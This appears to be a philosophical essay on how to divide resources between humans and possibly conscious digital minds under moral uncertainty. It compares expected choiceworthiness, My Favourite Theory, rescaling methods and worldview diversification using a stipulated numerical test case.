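# Splitting resources between biological and digital minds under moral uncertainty

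## Why biological and digital minds compete for the same resources

A digital mind is a mind, or something that appears to be one, running on computer hardware instead of a brain. The term covers emulations of human brains, AI systems with lasting goals and their own personality, and kinds of software not yet built. Writers use it in two senses. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts, count only computer systems capable of subjective experience, which excludes a program that feels nothing, even if it is intelligent. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits, such as consistent goals and general intelligence, and leaves open whether the system feels anything. The second sense suits the problem of dividing resources better, because much of the difficulty comes from not knowing whether these systems have feelings.

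Energy, land, raw materials and computer chips that go to digital minds cannot also go to biological humans. How much each group should get depends on whether digital minds matter morally. Nobody knows whether they do, and there could soon be many of them. Shiller estimates hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median expert gave a 90% chance that computers can in principle have experiences and a 73% chance that someone will eventually build one that does. They warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

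### More welfare from the same resources

Digital minds may be able to turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. This possibility, more than their numbers, makes sharing resources with them an unusual problem. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a creature, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being. If the monster gains more from every sacrifice than everyone else loses, utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such a being could exist as software. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", for a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and list nine ways one could come about.

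The simplest reason for competition is that both kinds of mind need energy to live, and digital minds may need less. Suppose the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. It could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. These figures are hypothetical, and David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer little support for the claim that digital subsistence will be cheaper, beyond the falling price of hardware.

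Digital minds can also be copied. A human baby takes nine months and then needs raising, whereas a copy of a mature digital mind is ready as soon as there is hardware to run it, so a digital population could grow exponentially until hardware or energy ran out. Mathers objects that this confuses total welfare with welfare per unit of resources, since a huge digital population might well produce most of the world's welfare without producing more per unit than humans do. He is right, but copying still matters because a human who already has plenty gains little from more, while the next unit of resources can always go to a new digital copy, which gains as much from it as the first copy did.

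Subjective speed has a similar effect. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions. Such a mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Doubling the speed takes nearly double the hardware, so running faster does not by itself produce more experience per chip. But it lets a single rich digital mind keep converting wealth into subjective life at a nearly constant rate, which no human can do.

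These arguments rely on the rule that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, which Bostrom and Shulman state explicitly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Even someone who accepts that rule may struggle to apply it. As Shiller points out, one model on one cluster of chips might converse with a hundred different users, and it is unclear how many minds that makes. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a single popular model could amount to millions of beings with moral claims if each conversation has its own subject of experience.

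The other six paths are more speculative:

- **Hedonic skew.** Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, so that a digital mind spends more of its life in pleasant states.
- **Hedonic range.** They could also make pleasures stronger than any a brain can produce. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal can do as much good, so evolution had more reason to make pain intense than pleasure.
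- **Inexpensive preferences.** A mind could want something trivially easy to supply, for instance that at least fourteen stars exist.
- **Preference strength.** A mind could want things more strongly than any human does. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is hard to make sense of without a common scale for different minds' desires.
- **Objective goods and flourishing.** If knowledge, friendship or achievement are good in themselves, a digital mind could have far more of them.
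- **Mind scale.** The most efficient mind might be tiny or gigantic. It would be a coincidence if it were exactly human-sized.

No single theory of well-being makes all nine relevant, and the argument could hold even if several failed. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were more skeptical. Asked what share of digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind, they gave a median of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. But that question was about capacity per individual. Many ordinary digital minds that each need few resources could be very efficient as a group, even if none came near 1,000 times a human's capacity.

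Biological and digital minds can compete for resources even under non-utilitarian policies. If a state paid every resident, human or digital, the same basic income, a fast-copying digital population could stretch the budget until each payment fell below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead gave equal weight to equal benefits, most of the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to run. Mathers reasonably replies to the first problem that many states already pay disabled people more because they need more, and few call that unfair to everyone else. Greater need could justify a larger stipend for humans, but it doesn't show that spending the money this way does the most good.

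### Two errors, and no agreed way to rule either out

Dividing resources between humans and machines risks two errors. One is to give everything to machines that feel nothing, so that humans lose all they have and nobody gains. The other is to deny minds that matter the resources they need. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes both errors and considers the second worse, because he thinks wasting resources on insentient machines is bad but failing to protect sentient ones is catastrophic. This ranking is plausible for the precautions he has in mind, which require few resources. It is much less obvious when all resources are at stake, because the waste then includes everything humans could have lived on.

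Informed people disagree about whether digital minds could be conscious. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) disputes the reasons for taking the future sentience of computational AI seriously. He objects, among other things, that computational functionalism, the theory that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, assumes the point at issue. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the causal powers of biological mechanisms. Bostrom and Shulman, however, hold that a faithful enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AI systems built quite differently could be too. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) predicts that governments and companies will probably face policy decisions about AI within several years, and that the science of consciousness is unlikely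 to reach consensus by then.

Two opposing views are enough to show the problem. On the inclusive view, digital minds can be conscious, and their welfare adds to the total just as human welfare does. On the biological-only view, spending resources on digital minds does no good in itself, either because the machines feel nothing (a factual claim) or because their feelings do not count (a moral claim).

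### Acting without knowing which view is right

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that would remain even if you knew all the ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she must give it away because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

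Two terms help describe her position. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that a view is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favors an option, all things considered. It can come in amounts. On some theory, for example, the bed nets might be slightly more choiceworthy than a gift to a local school and vastly more choiceworthy than dinner.

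Choosing well under moral uncertainty depends on how much is at stake if we are wrong, as well as how likely we are to be wrong. Picking the likeliest view and doing what that view recommends can therefore be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

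The doctor in Jackson's example has one patient and one scale on which to compare relief, cure and death. Rival moral theories may not share a scale. An intertheoretic comparison measures a gain on one theory against a gain on another, and it is hard to say what would make such a comparison true. Many theories specify only how their own value differences compare with each other, such as that one improvement is twice as important as another. Multiplying every number in such a theory by 1,000 changes nothing within the theory, but it makes the theory 1,000 times more influential in any sum that includes a second theory. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, reports that skeptics regard this as an insuperable barrier to hedging against moral error. He proposes comparing theories only within groups whose shared principles are strong enough to support a comparison.

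### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the division of resources only briefly, by way of three policies:

- (A) 100% of resources to humans;
- (B) 100% to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, they estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B. They add that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would be far more than everything humans own today. If both estimates hold, each side gives up very little under C. They give four reasons for making C more likely and both A and B less likely: it hedges against moral error, reflects the fact that people hold different moral views, makes sense as a bargain between parties who could otherwise fight, and is politically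 realistic.

The 90% figure is the weak point. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reach it, and guesses that they rely on diminishing returns, with more resources adding little once everyone is extremely well off. He also notes that Bostrom had suggested earlier, in "Astronomical Waste", that advanced technology might give humans new, highly resource-intensive ways to live better, in which case returns need not diminish so fast. The disagreement is between a satiable view of human welfare, on which a small amount of resources secures most of the possible gain, and a linear view, on which each additional unit is worth as much as the one before.

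The four reasons also don't determine how resources should be divided. Elsewhere in the chapter, when discussing uncertainty about the value of creating new lives, Shulman and Bostrom say the answer depends on how one handles that uncertainty. One approach would give everything to super-beneficiaries even if that is unlikely to be the best use of resources. Another would set some aside for existing humans even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries is probably best. They find the second more plausible but don't work out a method that leads to it.

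### A test case

Comparing methods requires specific numbers, but Shulman and Bostrom don't assign credences to any view. The case below is invented, so any resulting share is only an illustration.

The human share *h* is the fraction of all resources reserved for biological humans. The inclusive view has credence *p* = 0.6 and the biological-only view has *q* = 0.4. The efficiency ratio *K*, set at 1,000, is the welfare that digital minds would produce per unit of resources, relative to humans, if they are conscious. Human welfare equals *h* if it is linear in resources, or *h* to the power 0.01 if it is satiable, so in both cases it is 1 when humans have everything. On the biological-only view, only human welfare counts. On the inclusive view, total welfare also includes *K*(1 − *h*) from digital minds.

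With an exponent of 0.01, each tenfold cut in the human share of resources lowers human welfare by about 2.3% from its level before that cut. Reducing the share from 100% to 0.01% takes four such cuts and leaves humans with 91% of their original welfare, in line with the estimate for policy C.

| Policy | Biological-only, linear | Biological-only, satiable | Inclusive, linear | Inclusive, satiable |
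|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (*h* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (*h* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C (*h* = 0.0001) | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 999.90 | 1,000.81 |

C is a fine compromise if human welfare is satiable, but a terrible one if it is linear, because humans then keep only a ten-thousandth of what they could have had. The last column shows that with satiable humans, C beats B even on the inclusive view, because the 0.01% produces 0.91 units of welfare if it goes to humans and only 0.1 if it goes to digital minds. This would no longer hold if *K* were above roughly 9,100.

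Bostrom and Shulman suggest some possible minimum shares. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for every person. For eight billion people, that adds up to 0.0008% of the total, which gives 89% of maximum human welfare on the satiable curve. Another, for which they think the case is weaker, is around 10% for existing humanity as a whole, which gives 98% of maximum welfare on the same curve.

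This model is simplified. The credences are stipulated, and McClelland would say that any real estimate of the chance that an AI is conscious has a large margin of error. Holding *K* constant means that digital welfare never has diminishing returns, although some of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that welfare increases in proportion to computing power. The model also assumes that all digital lives are good, whereas about a fifth of those who answered that survey's question on this expected digital welfare to be negative on balance. It leaves out animals and how humans divide their share among themselves. The satiable curve overstates human welfare at very small shares. It gives humans 81% of their maximum welfare on a billionth of the resources, regardless of the total, but in a small enough economy a billionth would not feed them.

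The case depends more on two further simplifications. First, it assumes that both views measure human welfare in the same units, which stipulates an intertheoretic comparison that skeptics think is impossible. This is less arbitrary than it might be, since the two views agree about humans and differ only over what else to count, but someone who holds the biological-only view for moral reasons could still reject the common unit. Second, it assumes a fixed stock of resources that someone divides once. In reality, digital minds would produce much of the wealth in question, and Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good split than to keep either side from trampling the other once digital minds exist.

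## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness: weighing each view by its stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, with each moral view weighted by its credence. The average for an option *A* is:

(credence in view 1 × choiceworthiness of *A* on view 1) + (credence in view 2 × choiceworthiness of *A* on view 2) + …

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin that wins you £10 on heads and loses you £1,000 on tails. You are as likely to win as to lose, but you would be foolish to take the bet because you would lose £495 on average. Likewise, under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a less likely view with a lot at stake can outweigh a more likely view with little at stake.

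MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by pointing out that averaging is already the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts of any kind. Nobody uses a separate decision rule for biology, and they think a separate rule for morality would be just as arbitrary. They recommend plain averaging only when the views can be measured on the same scale.

The simplest rival is My Favourite Theory, which means acting on the view you find most likely and ignoring the rest. It needs no shared scale, but it doesn't account for stakes. If you have 51% credence in a view on which an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% in a view on which the same act is a disaster, the theory requires you to do it.

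My Favourite Theory also depends on how you count views. In the test case, the inclusive view is the favorite, with a credence of 0.6. Suppose you split it into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, one that includes only emulations of human brains and one that also includes other AI systems. Both versions still support giving resources to digital minds, but the biological-only view, at 0.4, is now the favorite. With linear welfare, the human share therefore rises from 0 to 100%.

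The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair this by counting two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this would scatter real people's credence over a huge number of slightly different theories. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival theory would have to do what utilitarianism recommends, even if all 98 versions opposed it. MEC avoids the problem, because two versions of a theory with 30% credence each add as much to the average as one version with 60%.

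### What MEC leaves to humans

In the test case, the average simplifies to human welfare plus *pK*(1 − *h*), because the two views differ only over digital welfare.

If human welfare is linear, this is *h* + *pK*(1 − *h*). Moving all resources from humans to digital minds loses 1 unit of welfare and gains an expected *pK* units, so digital minds should get everything whenever *p* exceeds 1/*K*. If *K* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so even someone 99.8% sure that the machines feel nothing would have to give them all the world's resources. At *p* = 0.6, policy B (everything to digital minds) scores 600, policy C (0.01% to humans) scores 599.94 and policy A (everything to humans) scores 1.

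People often feel a strong pull towards splitting the resources in a case like this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a donor, James, who cannot decide whether poverty or animal suffering matters more. MEC supports splitting only if additional money does less and less good. If returns are constant, then under MEC the whole budget should go to the cause with the higher expected choiceworthiness per dollar, unless the two tie.

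Satiable human welfare does have diminishing returns, so here MEC recommends a split. The best split is the one at which a little more would do as much expected good in either place. For digital minds, the gain per unit of resources is always *pK*. For humans, with welfare equal to *h* to the power 0.01, it is 0.01 × *h*^(−0.99). Setting the two equal gives:

*h* = (0.01 / *pK*)^(1/0.99)

With *pK* = 600, the human share is about 0.0015%, which gives humans 89% of their maximum welfare. The share shrinks almost in inverse proportion to *K*. If *K* is a million instead of a thousand, humans get about 0.0000014%, which is too small a share for the satiable curve to be very meaningful.

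If A, B and C are the only options, C scores highest under MEC, with 600.85 against 600 for B. This matches Shulman and Bostrom's preference, but C stays ahead only while *K* is moderate. On the inclusive view alone, B overtakes C at a *K* of about 9,100, and averaging in the biological-only view raises that threshold only to about 15,200. MEC therefore favors the compromise only if digital minds aren't too efficient, even though very efficient digital minds are the reason for wanting a compromise.

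Satiable welfare guarantees humans some of the resources, but it can also leave them with far less than linear welfare would. Suppose *p* is only 0.05%. This is below the threshold for linear welfare, so if human welfare is linear, humans keep everything. If it is satiable, they keep 1.9%, because most of what they own adds little to their welfare and is better used for digital minds, even with so small a chance that those minds are conscious.

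### Why the view with more at stake tends to win

Greaves and Ord studied this pattern in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. They apply a version of MEC, which they call "expected moral value", to someone who is unsure how to rank populations. Besides the total view, the candidates include the average view, on which only average welfare matters, and person-affecting views, which count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Greaves and Ord found that as the number of lives at stake grows, expected moral value eventually favors the option that is best on the total view, even if your credence in the total view is tiny and that option is worse on most of the other views.

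This is because the stakes grow on the total view but not on the others. Suppose one person is added whose life is good but below average. On the total view, this improves the world by that person's welfare, however many others exist. On the average view, it makes the world worse, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because one person barely changes the average of a large population. With space settlement, the benefit on the total view grows with every settler, while person-affecting views count only the burden on people alive at the time, which is the same whether the settlements hold a million people or a trillion.

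Greaves and Ord also checked whether realistic numbers are large enough for the total view to prevail. In one example, humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, which makes 10,000 future generations. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its welfare to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the expected gain is a tenth of one generation's welfare and the loss is a thousandth, so the net benefit is 99 times the loss that a person-affecting view counts. The total view then prevails if it has more than about 1% of the credence that the person-affecting view has. If humanity settles 100,000 planets and each settlement lasts 200,000 years, they put the ratio at 100 million to one.

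Strictly speaking, the view that prevails is often a critical-level view, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. The total view is the special case in which the threshold is zero. If you have 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a threshold of 5, the average is the same as if you had 50% credence in a view with a threshold of 1. This could matter for digital minds because a vast number of barely happy copies might fall below the threshold, and creating them would then count as a loss.

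The test case has the same structure. On the biological-only view, moving everything from humans to digital minds loses 1 unit, regardless of *K*. On the inclusive view with linear welfare, the move gains *K* − 1 units, which is 999 here and grows without limit as *K* increases.

All this depends on how one compares the two views. Greaves and Ord's figures, like the test case, are based on the assumption that a given benefit to an existing person has the same value under both views. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that several comparisons can be reasonable and that practical conclusions often depend on the choice among them.

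### The fanaticism objection

Fanaticism means letting a very improbable view determine what to do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. Even a tiny credence in insect suffering, multiplied by that number, outweighs her other concerns, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to a project that she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

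MEC has the same implication for someone who is almost sure that digital minds feel nothing. Their credence only has to exceed 1/*K*, so if *K* is a billion, just over one in a billion is enough. If good arguments lead a skeptic to lower *p*, MEC's recommendation still doesn't change if somebody else describes a proportionally more efficient machine.

Infinite stakes are an even worse problem for MEC. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so under MEC he should let the ten people die. But he should presumably also have some credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinite amounts on each side, so their averages are undefined and MEC gives no answer.

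MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to the fanaticism problem is that it also arises when people are uncertain only about facts. In Nick Bostrom's example "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you. However unlikely this is, he can always promise enough to make the expected payoff favorable. MacAskill and colleagues think that whatever solves this problem will probably solve moral fanaticism too.

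They also suggest spreading credence over several ways of comparing the views. Doug could give some credence to a comparison on which utilitarians and absolutists agree about the value of a life, and some to one on which they agree about the badness of a lie. On the second comparison, saving lives is also infinitely important, so with enough credence in it he may lie. But this doesn't help when the stakes are finite and lopsided. In the linear test case, suppose you give 90% credence to a comparison on which the inclusive view has stakes of 1, the same as the biological-only view, and 10% to the original one, on which it has stakes of 999. The inclusive view's average stakes are still about 101, so digital minds still get everything. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the high-stakes comparison will dominate in such cases, although he worries about fanaticism if its credence is very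 small.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, disputes the main reply. He argues that none of the remedies decision theorists have proposed for ordinary uncertainty transfers easily to moral uncertainty.

One remedy is to say that value has an upper limit. That might be true of what one person wants, but on the total view each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. The problem remains if you give any credence to a view like this.

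Another remedy is to be cautious about large moral gambles by converting choiceworthiness into a "utility" that levels off, then averaging the utilities. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which is close to *x* when *x* is small and never exceeds 100. This prevents a view with a credence of 0.00001 and stakes of a million from determining the choice. But it also hides real differences. An option worth 100,000 on one view and an option worth 10,000 on another both get a utility of roughly 100, so the second is chosen if its view has 51% credence.

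In the test case, the choice of ceiling would more or less determine the human share. With linear welfare, *p* = 0.6 and *K* = 1,000, Baker's function gives humans 57% of all resources, because digital welfare beyond a few hundred units counts for almost nothing. Doubling the ceiling from 100 to 200 (and stretching the curve to match) cuts the human share to 13%, and with a ceiling above about 230, humans get nothing. It is hard to see what could justify one ceiling over another. Baker adds that you should also be unsure whether caution is appropriate at all, and if you average over that doubt, the rule without a ceiling may dominate again.

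A third remedy is to ignore possibilities you know are false. You may know that the mugger has no magical powers, but Baker doubts that anyone knows that all high-stakes moral theories are false. He points to amplified theories, which agree with a familiar theory about every choice and give the same reasons, but hold that everything matters, say, a million times more. Little evidence could count against the amplified version without also counting against the original.

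Amplification can push the human share in either direction. Suppose that 0.001 of the 0.4 credence in the biological-only view belongs to a version on which human welfare matters a million times more than usual. In the linear test case, this version contributes 1,000 units in favor of humans and the inclusive view contributes about 599 against, so a theory with 0.1% credence moves the human share from 0 to 100%. This seems to me the most damaging form of the objection, because nobody has a good way to decide how much credence amplified theories deserve.

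Baker concludes that MEC is much less plausible than rivals that aren't fanatical. But avoiding fanaticism has costs too. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
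- **Timidity:** passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- **Non-transitivity:** denying that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X must be better than Z.

A chain of trades shows why. You start with a guaranteed benefit and can repeatedly swap what you have for a gamble with 90% of the chance of success and ten times the prize. Each swap looks attractive. After 100 swaps, the prize is 10^100 times the original benefit, but the chance of winning it is below 0.003%. If every swap is an improvement, and a series of improvements leaves you better off overall, you should take the final gamble, which is reckless. If you refuse one of the swaps and would still refuse it for a far larger prize, you are timid. If you accept every swap but still prefer the original benefit to the final gamble, your preferences are not transitive.

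MEC is reckless when the stakes have no limit. Capping utility or ignoring every probability below some threshold makes it timid. My Favourite Theory is extremely timid. Under it, humans in the linear test case keep everything if *p* is 0.49 and nothing if *p* is 0.51, whatever the value of *K*.

The objection to MEC at *p* = 0.6, however, is about risk and fairness to humans rather than fanaticism, and it would remain even if someone solved the problem of tiny probabilities. Greaves and Ord distinguish absurd bets, such as Pascal's Mugging, from sensible ones, such as insuring a house that will probably never burn down. They consider the total view's influence over extinction and space settlement sensible, partly because they think nobody should have much less than 1% credence in the total view or its critical-level relatives. The same defense covers a 60% credence in digital minds. But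 Greaves and Ord also rely on the total view overriding only mild preferences in their examples, whereas MEC would leave every human with nothing, despite a 40% chance that nobody benefits.

### Giving each view an equal say

Another way to limit the influence of high-stakes views is to rescale all the views before averaging them. The argument is that two views with the same credence should have the same influence, even if one involves larger numbers.

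The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every view the same range, meaning the same gap between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much power to views that sort all options into two groups. Their example is Sophie, who could lie to a murderer to save her family. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two ranges are equal, one lie is as bad on the first view as those ten billion lives are on the second, so the method requires her to tell the truth.

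They prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely a view's scores spread around their average. One of their arguments is that a view on which all options are equally good has no influence on any decision, so a view's influence should depend on how far its scores are from being all equal. If you plot a view's scores as coordinates, with one axis for each option, the distance to the nearest point where all scores are equal is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Views with equal variance therefore have equal influence. A second argument, based on how much a small increase in credence in a view would improve the decision by that view's own standards, leads to the same rule.

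With linear welfare, the choice between range and variance makes no difference in the test case. Each view's scores lie on a straight line, one rising with the human share and the other falling. After rescaling, the lines are equally steep whatever the value of *K*, so all the resources go to the kind of mind favoured by the view with more credence, as under My Favourite Theory.

The two methods give very different splits when welfare is satiable. The table shows the human share at the test case's credence of 0.6 and at 0.4. For the variance figures, every share from 0 to 100% counts as an option with equal weight.

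| Method | Linear, *p* = 0.6 | Linear, *p* = 0.4 | Satiable, *p* = 0.6 | Satiable, *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC with a shared unit | 0% | 0% | 0.0015% | 0.0022% |
| My Favourite Theory | 0% | 100% | 0.0009% | 100% |
| Equal range | 0% | 100% | 0.63% | 1.4% |
| Equal variance | 0% | 100% | 19% | 44% |

The gap between 0.63% and 19% comes from the shape of the satiable curve. Human welfare drops to zero if humans get nothing, but it is almost flat elsewhere. The range includes the full drop, but the drop adds little to the variance because shares near zero are a minute fraction of all the options. Measured by variance, the biological-only view therefore seems to have little at stake, so equalizing the variances magnifies it. This gives it about 29 times as much weight relative to the inclusive view as equalizing the ranges does. Differences between a human share of 5% and one of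 20%, which hardly matter on the biological-only view itself, then become large enough to affect the outcome.

Rescaling prevents fanaticism by removing nearly all the influence of stakes on MEC. (Bargaining between views also ignores *K*, because it too uses only comparisons within each view.) Baker illustrates the problem with someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding ethics of aid and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should spend far more on charity than on bowling and cocktails, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But after rescaling, Dudeism has as much influence as Singer's ethics.

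Equal say does not always protect humans either. Suppose digital minds are only 1.5 times as efficient as humans and human welfare is linear. Giving digital minds everything then gains 0.5 units on the inclusive view and loses 1 unit on the biological-only view. At *p* = 0.6, the expected gain is 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.4, so plain MEC gives everything to humans. Equal say gives everything to digital minds, because the inclusive view has more credence.

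MacAskill and colleagues reserve variance rescaling for views that cannot be compared at all, where there is no fact about which has more at stake. So it doesn't fit the test case, in which both views value human welfare equally. It would fit better if the biological-only view rested on a moral outlook so different that even a unit of human welfare meant something else.

### Which options count

Equalizing range or variance requires a list of options, and the list can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with Abdullah, who manages a charitable fund and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He has four applications:

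| Application | Value if all sentient species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are not a serious candidate, since cash transfers are better on both views. But including them increases the all-species view's range from 10 to 70, so when Abdullah rescales that view to match the other one, the differences between the three good applications shrink. With equal credence in the two views, including the rat experiments changes the winner from disease eradication to cash transfers, whether he equalizes range or variance.

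Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that are not dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. This fixes Abdullah's problem. In the test case with satiable welfare, even the inclusive view favors giving humans about 0.0009%, so any smaller share is worse on both views. Excluding those smaller shares removes most of the drop in human welfare from the range, and the human share under equal range rises from 0.63% to 5.9%.

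Equal variance is sensitive to the list of options in another way. The 19% figure assumes that every possible share has equal weight, so zero, as one point among infinitely many, has practically none. If the options are the whole percentages from 0 to 100, zero is one option in 101, and the large drop in welfare at zero affects the result. The best human share then falls to 2%. With zero removed from the list, it is 21%.

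MacAskill and colleagues recognize that variance depends on how the options are divided up, since splitting one option into two trivially different versions changes it. They respond by giving each option a size, so that the two versions together count as much as the original. This works if the sizes are known, but it doesn't determine them. Someone dividing resources could give equal weight to each percentage point or to each tenfold change, and neither is obviously right.

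It is also unclear whether the list should include only the options available now or all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the shorter list, because nobody can work out the variance over all conceivable options. With the shorter list, removing an option that would not have won can change which option wins. They accept this partly because human voters can misreport their rankings to gain an advantage, a problem that doesn't arise with moral theories. But humans and digital minds with competing interests could still argue over which divisions of resources to put on the list.

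## Worldview diversification: dividing resources into buckets

Worldview diversification means dividing your resources among several worldviews and spending each portion, or bucket, on whatever does best by that worldview's standards. Averaging the worldviews' scores, with or without rescaling, instead produces a single ranking of options. If welfare is linear in resources, the top option in that ranking is nearly always to give everything to biological minds or everything to digital minds.

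The idea comes from the large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), describes a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be moral, factual or about method, and are often hard to disentangle. He compares a malaria charity, which could save a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns against cages for hens, which could do the equivalent for a hen for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year matters as much for a hen as for a human, and none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. Even someone who values humans 10 to 100 times as much as hens should find the campaigns 100 to 1,000 times better. The two are roughly equal only for a narrow range of weights, so a funder who measures all giving on one scale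 will almost certainly spend everything on one cause.

The test case has the same structure, with digital minds in place of hens.

### Filling the buckets

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described a procedure with roughly four steps:

1. List the worldviews. The funder began with two disagreements, about whether animals count and whether the long-term future should dominate, which make four combinations. It then merged the two long-term combinations because they recommend much the same grants.
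2. Weigh the worldviews. The starting point is credence, which here means something like the probability that you would endorse the worldview after long reflection. The funder then adjusts for other criteria, such as how much is at stake.
3. Decide the size of each bucket. Staff write down the split they would choose and discuss their differences, and the people whose money it is make the final decision.
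4. Spend each bucket by its own standard. A grant only has to beat the last dollar spent from the same bucket, so nobody has to compare a hen with a child.

The funder expected to put at least half of its money into the long-term bucket. It also planned to give at least about 10% to "straightforward charity", which helps people in ways that don't depend on exotic reasoning, and would add money to reach that minimum if the other steps produced less.

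Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement under that new name, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. None is defined by a view about digital minds. The funder generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, but it doesn't claim to follow a precise formula.

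The adjustments in the second step could change the human share a lot. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a worldview with 20% credence whose opportunities, if it is correct, are 1,000 times as good as those of a rival with 80% credence. Splitting the money by credence would give the first worldview 20%, and maximizing expected value would give it everything. The funder expected to settle somewhere in between but had no rule for choosing the point. With linear welfare, the same compromise in the test case would allow any human share from 0 to 40%.

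A funder can also adjust the buckets to reflect deals that the worldviews might make if each had an advocate. For instance, the advocates could agree to enlarge the long-term bucket if the risk of civilizational collapse turns out to be high and shrink it if the risk is low. The funder can even honor a deal that the advocates would have made earlier, when they knew less. Open Philanthropy calls this a fairness agreement.

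Advocates of humans and digital minds could make a similar deal based on the efficiency ratio, *K*. Suppose welfare is linear in resources and *K* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. If humans get 40% either way, expected total welfare on the inclusive view is about 303. If they instead get 80% when *K* is 10 and 10% when it is 1,000, their average share rises to 45% and expected total welfare rises to about 451. Both sides gain in expectation without having to compare units across views. But if *K* turns out to be 1,000, as in the test case, humans get 10% instead of 40%.

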